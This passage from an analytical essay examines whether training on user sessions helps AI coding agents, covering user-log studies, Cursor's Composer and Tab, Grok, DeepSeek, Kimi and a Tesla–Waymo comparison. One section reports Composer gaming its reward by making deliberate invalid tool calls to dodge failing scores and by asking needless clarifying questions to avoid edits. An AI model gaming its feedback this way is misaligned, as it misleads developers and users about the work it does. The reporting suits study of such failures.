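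Ordinary training on logs is less reliable. In *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) turned complaints into pairs of better and worse answers. Fine-tuning or DPO on these pairs made models with 8 and 14 billion parameters worse in 10 of 16 comparisons. Their own method groups similar logs and trains a separate add-on for each group. If the complaints in a group differ greatly from what the model would have predicted, the add-on learns to criticise draft answers instead of writing them. The method raised the average score in all eight settings, by 0.8 to 6.1 points, but most of the tests used simulated users.

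### When the user can't see the outcome

In all these experiments, the user could at least read the answer. An agent may change a database or cancel a flight, and the customer has to rely on the agent's report of the result.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied agents that learn from such customers every day, in 127 simulated deployments lasting from 14 days to a year. Very small models, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, worked on 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that had been accepted. Depending on the experiment, acceptance was based on the true outcome, the agent's own judgment or a separate model's reading of the customer's reaction.

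In most deployments the agent worked in a simulated shop, where the customer knew whether the purchase was right. When the judge used true outcomes, the agent's score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. Agents that judged their own work improved at first and then declined. One judge recorded a success when a shopper thanked the agent for trying and left without buying anything. Three of five agents learned from such reactions on the first night and scored between 0 and 3 the next day. They had mostly stopped completing purchases, and they never recovered.

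Across 97 of the shop deployments, the share of failures among an agent's lessons correlated at −0.81 with its score on day 14. This is partly circular, because an agent that has already collapsed has only failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence, since every agent started at about the same level. Among the 20 agents whose judge read customers' reactions, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 finished below 28, and it had never accepted a lesson.

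Kongsilp then built a stricter judge, which first checks whether the customer has given a clear verdict. Four of five agents stayed close to the best possible result for two weeks. By day 60, their scores had fallen from 53–60 to 9–22, although at least 90% of their lessons were real successes. They got only about two lessons a day, but it is unclear whether that caused the decline.

The stricter judge failed in a different way on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, where Gemini 3 Flash played a customer who couldn't see the company's database. The judge generally interpreted the customer's thanks correctly, but the customer was often wrong about what had happened. As a result, 80% of the lessons the judge accepted came from failures. The larger agents' average success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Bad lessons explain only part of this drop, because agents that learned only from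 true successes also fell to 13%. This was partly because most of their lessons came from airline tasks and they got worse at other work.

The problem is worst when an agent usually fails. Suppose an agent succeeds on a share $s$ of its tasks, and customers thank it after a share $t$ of successes and a share $f$ of failures. The share of thanked attempts that are really failures is

$$\frac{(1-s)f}{(1-s)f + st}$$

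If customers thank an agent after half of its successes and a fifth of its failures, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time gets 9% of its thanks for failures, while one that succeeds 10% of the time gets 78% of its thanks for failures. These rates are illustrative, but they show why thanks are least reliable on the difficult tasks where an agent has the most to learn.

Detecting customers' reactions more accurately can't fix this problem. On the airline tasks, before any training, the judge detected approval after 30% of failures and only 6% of successes. Part of the gap is probably because success sometimes meant refusing what the customer wanted. A customer who gets a forbidden refund is happier than one the agent correctly refuses, much as jailbreakers are happier with a model that breaks its rules.

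### How much carries over to agents

These results apply most directly to how an agent talks to users and how well it understands their requests. The gains were largest on tests of what people like and much smaller on maths, coding and knowledge. The trained models had at most 14 billion parameters, and WildChat conversations average only 2.54 turns. Jin and colleagues raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but without usage data. They simulated users who pointed out mistakes in maths solutions, and paid human annotators had located those mistakes.

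Understanding requests is still useful on long tasks, since an agent that misreads the first message can waste hours. If users often complain that an agent has changed code they wanted left alone, training on those complaints could prevent many failures. That training would not necessarily help the agent plan a new payment system or find a fault the user can't locate.

The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues may be more useful because it can learn from a single trace. In the date-test session, the user's instruction to check the time zone should make the agent's rewrite of the calendar code look less likely in hindsight, while the decision to run the test first should look about as likely as before. The developer would then know which steps to discourage without having the agent attempt the task again. On the payment system, though, the method would have to use a complaint such as "refunds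 don't work" to pick out a few bad decisions among perhaps 1,000 steps. The published experiments used the method only on chat answers.

Programmers can check more of an agent's work than an airline's customers can, since they can run the code. But they may still approve a payment system that later charges some customers twice. Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do afterwards, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking, because politeness doesn't distort these actions. For the payment system, the equivalent might be an emergency repair, if the developer can link it to the original session.

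## What coding products report from training on their users' sessions

Cursor and GitHub have published results from training on what programmers do with a model's suggestions and edits. Only Cursor's results include numbers, and each company measured its own products.

### Fewer suggestions, more of them accepted

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, suggests a programmer's next change. Jackson and colleagues trained a new version on users' acceptances and rejections, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release each update and collect data for the next. The finished model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

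Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions for the same amount of typing. The change was mainly that they rejected fewer. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 30, so rejections would fall from 70 to about 49.

The reward encouraged this. In a simplified version that Jackson and colleagues describe, the model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and nothing for showing no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

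$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by showing nothing whenever $p$ is below 25%. It can raise its acceptance rate this way without writing any better code. GitHub Copilot had a separate filter for the same purpose in 2022, which used 11 facts about the situation, such as the programming language, and hid suggestions that scored below 15%.

Better timing probably doesn't explain the whole gain, though. If a filter removed 21 of every 100 suggestions and never removed one the user would have accepted, the acceptance rate would rise by about 27%. Real filters remove some good suggestions, so the new Tab probably also wrote slightly better ones. Programmers benefit from fewer interruptions either way, but this is weak evidence that usage data helps a model solve harder problems.

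### Composer 1.5 in live tests

Cursor then applied the same approach to its agent, Composer. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues published A/B tests of Composer 1.5 that compared users who got an updated model with users who got the existing one. The 2.28% rise in edits that stayed in the code comes from these tests. Users with the updated model also sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the agent responded 10.3% faster.

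This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because both groups use the product at the same time. Chance is also unlikely to explain the result. If users normally kept about 80% of edits, about 7,500 independent edits per group would be enough to detect a change of this size reliably, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions for each update.

The size of the improvement is harder to judge because Cursor published only the percentage changes, not the starting rates. If 2.28% is a relative increase, the absolute gain depends on what share of edits users already kept.

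| Edits kept before | Edits kept after | Fall in discarded edits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.1% | 2% |
| 80% | 81.8% | 9% |
| 90% | 92.1% | 21% |

A 21% fall in discarded edits would be a considerable improvement, while a 2% fall would be hard to notice.

A single comparison can't show whether each round of user data adds as much as the previous one, and Cursor hasn't published a series of results that would. Cursor still uses live feedback, which is noisy, to supplement simulated training. Before releasing an update, Cursor runs the model on CursorBench and other tests to check that learning from users hasn't made it worse at something else.

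### How Composer gamed its users' feedback

During this training, Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call deliberately when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Composer's second trick was to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Asking can be the right choice when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward limited how often Composer asked, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed the drop by monitoring the editing rate and changed the reward.

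The second trick also shows a weakness in retention as a measure. If an agent attempts only easy edits, users will keep a larger share of them, even though the agent gets less done. A rise in retention is therefore convincing evidence of improvement only if the agent completes at least as many requests as before, including the difficult ones.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because customers who need working code will complain. That is plausible for failures customers can see. But if an agent asks a reasonable-sounding question to avoid doing the work, the customer may answer it without realising why the agent asked.

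### What acceptance and retention leave out

Acceptance mainly measures whether a suggestion looks right when it appears. Retention is a better measure because the user has had time to run the code and find problems. Even so, bad code can stay in a project because nobody has noticed the problem, and good code can be removed because the user drops the feature.

Retention may be especially misleading for long tasks. If an agent building a payment system made 300 edits and the user kept 295, the retention rate would be over 98% even if one of the kept edits charged customers twice. Cursor expects feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, but its published results come from the shorter interactions that made up most of Composer's use.

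Neither measure accounts for the difficulty of the work, or for tasks that users never gave the agent. If a better agent encourages people to try harder requests, its retention rate could fall even as its ability improves. But both measures capture qualities that benchmarks often miss. *Composer 2 Technical Report* points out that coding benchmarks mostly test whether code works, while developers also care about its readability and how the agent behaves during a session. For example, a model can learn something useful when a user deletes a correct fix because it is needlessly complicated.

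### GitHub's employees and its new policy

GitHub built its first Copilot models from public data and hand-written code samples, and later added Microsoft employees' interactions. Acceptance rates then rose, but GitHub didn't say by how much. Copilot may have written better code or, as Tab did, made fewer suggestions that users were likely to reject.

GitHub made this claim while asking customers for their data, so a large measured gain would have helped its case. Since 24 April 2026, it has been able to train on interactions from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opt out. Earlier opt-outs still apply. GitHub doesn't use stored private repositories for training, but it may use private code that Copilot processes during a session. It can share the data with Microsoft but not with outside AI model providers.

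The first gains came from training on employees' sessions, so a large software company can get some of the benefit of usage data before it has any customers. GitHub argues for including customers' sessions because their work is more varied. That is reasonable, but GitHub hasn't published a comparison between models trained on employees' sessions and models trained on customers' sessions.

### Composer 2 and 2.5

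Composer 2, released in March 2026, improved much more on benchmarks. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor trained it further on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives these scores from Cursor's own runs.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
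|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2% | 65.9% | 47.9% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 76.8% | 66.5% |

Composer 2 gained 25 percentage points over Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench, which Cursor builds from its own engineers' requests, but only about 9 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of bugs in several programming languages. Cursor chose practice tasks to resemble common uses of its product, so the larger gain on CursorBench fits the view that usage data helps by showing what people ask for.

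Familiarity with Cursor's tools probably explains part of the gain too. Moonshot reports 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, nearly 8 points more than the same model scored in Cursor's setup. Composer 2 is therefore less than a point ahead of Moonshot's figure for Kimi, its starting model, on that benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, Composer 2 is still about 11 points ahead of Moonshot's figure.

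None of these scores isolates the effect of usage data. Composer 2 had additional training on code as well as reinforcement learning, and Cursor didn't publish results for a version whose practice tasks were chosen without regard to what its users ask for.

Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2, so its improvement can't come from a better starting model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* credits more training, more complex environments and new learning methods. Composer had begun to solve most of its practice problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones during training, which helps explain the 25-fold increase in synthetic tasks. Cursor evidently found it worthwhile to create tasks on a large scale even though it had an enormous supply of user sessions.

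*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on a coding index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 and GPT-5.5 scored 65, each running in its developer's coding agent at a high reasoning setting. The article notes that Cursor hasn't disclosed its additional pretraining and fine-tuning data, so user sessions could have contributed.

One of the new learning methods resembles how Kleine Buening and colleagues trained chatbots on users' next messages. Where Composer makes a mistake, Cursor adds a short hint to the trace, such as a list of available tools. It then trains the model to act without the hint more like it would with it. This lets Cursor correct one bad step in an attempt that runs to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A user's complaint could in principle serve as the hint, but Cursor describes hints made specifically for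 training and doesn't measure their effect separately.

### Trillions of tokens in Grok 4.5

The largest disclosed use of data from a coding product was to train Grok 4.5, released on 8 July 2026. Cursor trained the model with SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX. According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!*, they continued training a newly pretrained model on trillions of tokens of Cursor data. By comparison, NVIDIA's midtraining experiments used at most 500 billion tokens.

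Some of the Cursor data may not have been usage data in the strict sense. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* explains that the model could learn from existing software as well as from interactions between developers and agents. Cursor doesn't give the proportions, but a session that includes a large repository may contain far more tokens of existing code than of human reactions.

Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) reports that the resulting model, Grok 4.5, scored 16 points higher than Grok 4.3 on the company's general index of AI ability. On the company's coding index, Grok 4.5 scored 76, level with GPT-5.5 and just below Claude Fable 5. It used 1.9 million tokens per coding task, compared with 6.2 million for GPT-5.5 and 7.2 million for Fable 5.

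It would be a mistake to credit the 16 points to Cursor's users, because several other things changed at the same time:

- Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor.
- Its developers trained it on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips and invested in data filtering, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5*.
- The training mix also included research papers, scientific problems and other professional work.
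- Reinforcement learning used new environments with problems so difficult that even frontier models failed them. Groups of AI agents built these environments, some of which would have taken hundreds of engineers months.

Grok 4.5 improved partly in areas where coding sessions are unlikely to help much. Its accuracy on a test of factual knowledge rose from 35% to 52%, which Artificial Analysis links to the model's larger size. Cursor may have contributed more to the model's low token use, but not necessarily through its logs. When training Composer 2, Cursor had penalised unnecessary work in simulated sessions, and SpaceXAI may have borrowed that technique.

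CursorBench can't settle the question either, because its tasks come from work on Cursor's own code, and an old copy of that code accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training data. Cursor left the benchmark out of its published comparison because this gave the model an unfair advantage.

### Grok's later results

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. In April, it had obtained the right either to buy Cursor or to pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work. The purchase price covered customers, staff and software as well as data, so it doesn't show how much SpaceX valued the data alone. When it announced the completed sale, Cursor (2026) emphasised that it would gain access to SpaceX's computing power.

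Grok's position changed quickly over the following months. The table compares it with rivals on the general index at three dates. Scores from different rows aren't directly comparable because Artificial Analysis changed the index. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 59 in July and 61 in August.

| Date in 2026 | Best Grok model listed | Leading rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Grok 4.5: 54 | Claude Fable 5: 60; GPT-5.6 Sol: 59; Kimi K3: 57 |
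| 12 August | Grok 4.6: 61 | Claude Opus 5: 63; Claude Fable 5: 62; GPT-5.6 Sol: 61 |
| 27 October | none in the top six | Claude Opus 5.5: 58; GPT-6 Astra: 57; GPT-6.1 Sol: 55 |

The July scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026), which listed the best model from each company. By August, Grok 4.6 had nearly caught up with the leaders (Artificial Analysis, 2026). After a larger revision of the index in October, Anthropic and OpenAI models held the first five positions, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was sixth (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Cursor's data may have helped SpaceXAI catch up, but it didn't give the company a lasting lead. Usage data may still be valuable, since Anthropic and OpenAI also have popular coding agents.

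The results on long tasks are more informative. Grok 4.6 scored 88.4% on Terminal-Bench v2.1, about level with the best models, but it scored much lower than its rivals on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work lasting several hours. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) gives the company's own comparison.

| Test | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
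| Longer coding tasks (CursorBench 4.0) | 40.4% | 46.3% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| Long-horizon programming (DeepSWE v1.1) | 65.2% | 71.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Multi-hour office work (AA-Briefcase v1.1, rating) | 1,546 | 1,657 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
| Multi-hour command-line work (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 20.3% | 38.0% | 37.3% | 57.9% |

Grok 4.6 may have inherited its predecessor's training on Cursor data, and learning mostly from short sessions could explain its low score on Terminal-Bench 4.0. But it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on multi-hour office work and was close to it on CursorBench, so it wasn't weak at long tasks in general.

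Grok 4.7, released in September, nearly doubled Grok 4.6's Terminal-Bench score. SpaceXAI, which owns Cursor's logs, attributes the improvements to a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning, weighted towards problems that take many hours. Its announcement doesn't mention additional user data. SpaceXAI also ran Grok 4.7 at a higher reasoning setting than Grok 4.6, which may explain some of the difference in scores.

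## Frontier agents from developers with few users

If agents had to learn from their users to reach the frontier, developers with few users would lag far behind and those with the most users would lead. A single frontier agent from a developer with few users would show that usage data isn't essential, though the data could still be useful, because the same developer might have done even better with more of it.

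A developer's total number of users can also be misleading, because agent sessions contain information that ordinary chats lack. The number of people who use its agents and let it see the results matters most. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so other companies can run the models and keep the logs. When Cursor built Composer on a Kimi model, for example, Composer's users shared their sessions with Cursor, not with Kimi's developer, Moonshot.

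### DeepSeek's practice tasks

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose chatbot topped Apple's US app chart in January 2025. It had many chat users, but it didn't train its agents on their requests. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the prompts for the agents' reinforcement learning were synthetic or taken from the internet, "rather than obtained from actual user interactions". DeepSeek built tens of thousands of programming environments from bug reports and fixes on GitHub. For more general work, an AI agent created another 1,827 environments, along with their tools, tasks and solutions.

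DeepSeek's next models came close to the leading models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro solved 80.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. V4-Pro was further behind on Terminal-Bench 2.0, scoring 67.9% to GPT-5.4's 75.1%. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. On 30 difficult tasks from DeepSeek's own engineers, V4-Pro solved 67%, one task fewer than Claude Opus 4.5, which was then about seven months old.

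V4.1-Flash followed in September 2026. DeepSeek kept its existing training algorithms and concentrated on making better tasks and environments. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" from this stage of training to the scale, variety and checkability of the synthetic data and environments. But V4.1-Flash is nearly twice the size of V4-Flash and had more pretraining, so the new tasks can't explain the whole difference between the two models.

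By this time, DeepSeek was also drawing on some usage data. Employees and outside partners could volunteer sessions from their daily work, and employees reported cases where the model had failed. DeepSeek built imitations of the software tools that appeared in these sessions and turned the failures into practice tasks. For coding, it selected sessions that were very complex or had gone badly. An AI agent chose a point in each session as the start of a new task and designed several difficult ways to continue the work. Other agents then built the environment, attempted the task and looked for faults in it. DeepSeek used the same process to make tasks from public GitHub projects.

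This fits the view that logs are mainly useful for deciding what to train on. DeepSeek hasn't published the number of sessions or tested how well the model would have done with GitHub tasks alone. But a company can collect sessions from its employees and partners without having millions of customers.

DeepSeek compared V4.1-Flash with Moonshot's Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and two leading American models.

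| Test | V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 90.6% | 88.3% | 88.2% | 89.1% | 88.8% |
| Long-horizon programming (DeepSWE v1.1) | 74.2% | 67.5% | 66.9% | 74.0% | 73.0% |
| Business software (AutomationBench) | 54.8% | 46.7% | 48.8% | 50.3% | 45.8% |
| ProgramBench, attempts scoring at least 95% | 20.3% | 17.5% | 19.0% | 37.0% | 23.0% |
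| Multi-hour command-line work (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 31.2% | 12.6% | 37.9% | 51.8% | 39.9% |

V4.1-Flash matched or beat both American models on the first three tests, which is strong evidence that a developer can build a very good agent without large numbers of customer sessions. Opus 5 was far ahead on the last two. DeepSeek attributes its model's Terminal-Bench 4.0 score to a lack of the expert scientific knowledge that it associates with larger models. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi K3 is about five times as large as V4.1-Flash and scored much lower. A lack of long customer sessions might also have limited V4.1-Flash, but GLM-5.3 came within two points of GPT-5.6 Sol even though Z.ai has far fewer users than OpenAI.

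Reinforcement learning on constructed tasks improved DeepSeek's results on long tasks, and scores rose as training continued. Scores on Terminal-Bench 3.0 rose further when DeepSeek let the model work with up to a million tokens at once.

### Kimi, GLM, MiniMax and Qwen

Moonshot was already generating agent training data on a large scale in July 2025, when *Kimi K2* (2025) described reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments. A year later, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in 51 million small virtual machines, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

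Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) acknowledges that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. But K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on all eight coding tests that Moonshot reported. On SWE Marathon, one of those tests, it scored 42%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 39% and Fable 5 at 35%. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3 came second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, which tests multi-hour office work. In one demonstration, K3 worked for 48 hours without help to design a simple chip, which it then tested in simulation.

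Moonshot did have some usage data. It sells its own coding and office agents, and it based its internal office tests on patterns and problems in real users' work. The company hasn't said whether it also trained K3 on those users' sessions.

Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) credits part of the model's progress to a form of reinforcement learning for long tasks. The training is asynchronous, which generally means the model can keep learning from finished attempts while longer ones are still running. Z.ai has since improved its models quickly. GLM-5.2 scored 46.2% on DeepSWE in Moonshot's July comparison, and GLM-5.3 scored 66.9% in DeepSeek's September comparison.

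MiniMax drew on public sources and paid experts. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes programming tasks made from GitHub code changes in more than ten languages, command-line tasks made from questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow, and requests for new apps based on templates that engineers wrote. The resulting model, M2.7, scored 56.2% on SWE-bench Pro, close to the 57.7% that DeepSeek measured for GPT-5.4. It scored 57.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, about 18 points below GPT-5.4. M2.7 uses only about 10 billion parameters for each token, which may explain part of that gap.

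Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, has described its methods most clearly for a specialised research agent. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) says that Alibaba generated training data automatically for every stage, without costly human annotation. The agent, which has 30.5 billion parameters, achieved leading results on several tests of online research. This doesn't show how Alibaba trains its general Qwen models, but *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) concludes from the technical reports on Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2 that synthetic data "forms the core of agentic RL". It adds that none of these developers released their synthetic datasets, so outsiders can't check their contents.

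Projects that publish more of their methods give similar results. Researchers at Ohio State University trained the research agents in *QUEST* (2026) entirely on synthetic tasks. Across eight benchmarks, their largest model approached and sometimes beat the results of closed commercial agents. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a group of fully open models for agentic work. The largest ranked first or second on most agentic and coding tests against GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3 and two other open models. Its developers used about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text in pretraining and added agent traces well before the final stage. These models are weaker evidence about the frontier because they were compared mainly with other open models.

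### Anthropic before August 2025

Anthropic built leading coding agents before it began asking consumers for their data. Until August 2025, it did not train on consumers' chats by default, except for conversations its safety systems had flagged, feedback users chose to submit, and chats from users who had explicitly agreed. Early documentation for Claude Code also ruled out training generative models on feedback from that product.

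Claude was already very good at programming in May 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4 solved 72.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 72.1% for OpenAI's specialised coding model, codex-1, and 63.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic reached the frontier without routine access to customers' coding sessions for training.

Anthropic still had other ways to learn from use. Its employees could work with unreleased models, and business customers could describe problems without sharing their logs. In February 2025, Anthropic also published an analysis of what people asked Claude to do, based on millions of anonymised conversations. This analysis could have helped it choose practice tasks even if it never trained on the conversations.

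Anthropic has remained near the top since it began training on the sessions of consumers who allow it, but that doesn't show whether the change helped. Over the same period, it released larger models, had more computing power and probably trained on many more constructed tasks. Its rivals were improving too, so even a large benefit from usage data might not have improved its position.

### Do the companies with the most users lead?

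The companies with the largest audiences don't consistently have the best agents. Mark Zuckerberg said in May 2025 that Meta's assistant had a billion monthly users. In October 2025, OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and Google reported 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app. Anthropic had a much smaller consumer audience.

A year later, Anthropic ranked ahead of OpenAI and Google on Artificial Analysis' general index, and Meta had no model in the top six. Evidently, a developer can have an assistant with a billion users and still not have a leading agent.

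Ranking developers by total users is a weak test of the value of agent sessions, however. Quick questions to Meta's assistant inside WhatsApp provide little information about how to repair a large program. Anthropic and OpenAI both have popular coding agents, so a ranking by agent use might match capability much better. Few companies publish comparable figures for agent use, and fewer still reveal how many of those sessions they can train on.

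Even if the agents with more users were consistently more capable, this wouldn't show that usage data made them better. Programmers choose good coding agents, so capable agents attract users whether or not the developer learns anything from those users.

### Copying from rivals

A company with few users might still benefit from usage data indirectly by training on the outputs of a rival's model, a form of distillation. If Claude learned from its users to fix a certain kind of bug, another model could learn the same skill by training on Claude's solutions.

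In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said the companies were targeting skills that included coding and tool use. The same month, OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a memo to a US congressional committee.

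DeepSeek answered an earlier version of this charge in 2025, when it published a paper on its R1 model in a scientific journal, though that answer doesn't cover its newer agents. It said that it hadn't deliberately copied OpenAI's models, but that its training data included web pages with text generated by those models.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* discloses that MiniMax used other models' traces. For office work and online research, MiniMax collected them from "a rotating set of strong teacher models", which the paper doesn't name. DeepSeek's final models also learn from teachers, but for V4 these were specialist models that DeepSeek had trained itself.

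Distillation could explain a lot of the Chinese companies' progress. A rival's model can supply traces of the first successes that reinforcement learning needs, and it can grade attempts when no program can check the result. Even DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges could therefore matter more than one would expect from so few.

It is less clear how much of the benefit of usage data would pass from one model to another. Anthropic's models before late 2025 had learned little from customers' sessions, so copying them would mostly pass on skills learned from other sources. Newer Claude models could pass on more of the benefit, as could OpenAI's, because OpenAI has long trained on consumer chats by default. Copying also does not easily explain why V4.1-Flash beat both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench. If DeepSeek did copy them, its own training probably improved the model further.

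### Money and staff

The companies with the most paying users can also afford more computing power, larger models and more training environments. If a company gained ten times as many users and ten times as much revenue, and spent it all on computing, its agents would probably improve even if it deleted every user session. Comparing companies therefore can't separate the effect of revenue from the effect of usage data.

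The same problem applies to the companies that lag. US export controls limit Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, so DeepSeek might trail on the hardest tasks because it lacks computing power. If it had unlimited chips and still trailed, a shortage of customer sessions would be a more convincing explanation.

Employees are another source of usage data for companies with few customers. In a DeepSeek survey of 85 developers and researchers who used V4-Pro for coding, 52% said it was ready to be their main coding model, and another 39% leaned towards yes. An early version of Kimi K3 did most of the Moonshot team's work optimising low-level code for AI chips. Employees' coding sessions are especially useful for improving a coding agent because the users are experts who can explain what went wrong.

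### Catching up and taking the lead

These cases suggest that a developer can get close to the frontier without a large supply of customer sessions. V3.2's agentic reinforcement learning used no prompts from users, and Anthropic reached the front in coding before it trained on customers' sessions by default. V4.1-Flash did use sessions from employees and partners, but a small company could obtain those too.

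It is harder to tell what a developer needs to take the lead. DeepSeek and Moonshot acknowledge that their models still trail the best American ones, and usage data might help with some of their weaknesses. DeepSeek's employees complained that V4-Pro misread vague requests. Moonshot warns that K3 can make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, which it attributes to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks. It also concedes a "noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the two leading models. A developer with many customers would see these problems often and could learn from how users correct the model.

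But the largest gap in DeepSeek's comparison is on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where an agent works alone for hours and a program checks the result. Users' reactions seem less likely to help with that kind of work than with vague requests. Anthropic and OpenAI may have learned something useful from their customers' longest sessions, or they may simply have had more computing power and better practice tasks.

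## A comparison from driving: fleet data against simulation

People who disagree about usage data often cite self-driving cars as a precedent. Tesla gathers driving data from millions of customers' cars. Alphabet's Waymo runs a much smaller fleet of its own and trains its software heavily in simulation. Waymo is far ahead in driverless taxis, which suggests that customers' data is not decisive.

The two companies' approaches overlap, though. Waymo also learns from its cars' real trips and doesn't think simulation can replace them, and Tesla presented its own learned driving simulator in 2025.

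### What a customer's car sends to Tesla

Cars record far more video than Tesla could transmit or store, so software in each car selects what to upload. Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI team, said in a 2021 conference talk that the team had written 221 triggers, conditions that make a car save a short clip and send it to Tesla. One trigger fired when the radar and camera readings of the vehicle ahead didn't match, and another when the software kept detecting an object and then losing it.

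Tesla labelled the clips afterwards, which is easier than labelling them live because later frames show what each object turned out to be. The team retrained its model on these clips and installed the new version in customers' cars in "shadow mode", where it made predictions but didn't steer. The triggers then found clips that the new version handled badly, and the team repeated the cycle seven times.

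Tesla has since changed much of this system. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla now relies on cameras alone, with an "end-to-end" neural network that turns the images directly into steering commands.

The argument for fleet data is that millions of cars encounter more unusual situations than any test fleet could. Nobody could search all their video by hand, so the triggers are needed to find those situations. An AI developer does much the same thing when it searches its agents' logs for interrupted sessions.

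However, a Tesla customer is usually driving or supervising the software. If the customer takes over, the clip shows how they avoided the problem but not what the software would have done next.

### From a recorded drive to a simulation

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two training loops. In the outer loop, a model called the Critic searches recordings of driverless trips for poor driving. Waymo generates better alternatives to that driving, trains its driving software on them and tests the result in simulation before releasing it. In the inner loop, Waymo trains the software in simulation with reinforcement learning.

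Suppose a car cut in front of a Waymo vehicle, which braked, and the driver behind then braked too. Engineers want to know what would happen if a new version of the software changed lanes instead. The simulation can start from the recorded road layout, traffic lights and positions of everyone nearby, then repeat a short cycle:

1. The driving software chooses how to steer and brake for the next fraction of a second.
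2. The simulator moves the car, and models of the other road users choose their responses.
3. The simulator calculates what the car would detect from its new position and passes this to the driving software.

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) ran a cycle like this at Waymo. It repeated ten times a second for 30 seconds, so each test involved 300 decisions. Some of the other road users followed their recorded paths, while others could react. The driving software received every road user's position directly, so the simulator didn't have to produce camera images. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a system in which one program updates the positions and a second generates the camera images.

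Replaying the recording fails once the simulated car does something the recorded car didn't. If it changes lanes, the driver behind still brakes for a car that is no longer there, and a vehicle in the next lane may drive straight through it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes replayed traffic as "completely indifferent to your actions".

Simulators that only reconstruct a recorded scene also break down visually when the car strays too far from its original route (Waymo, 2026), because the cameras recorded the road from the original lane.

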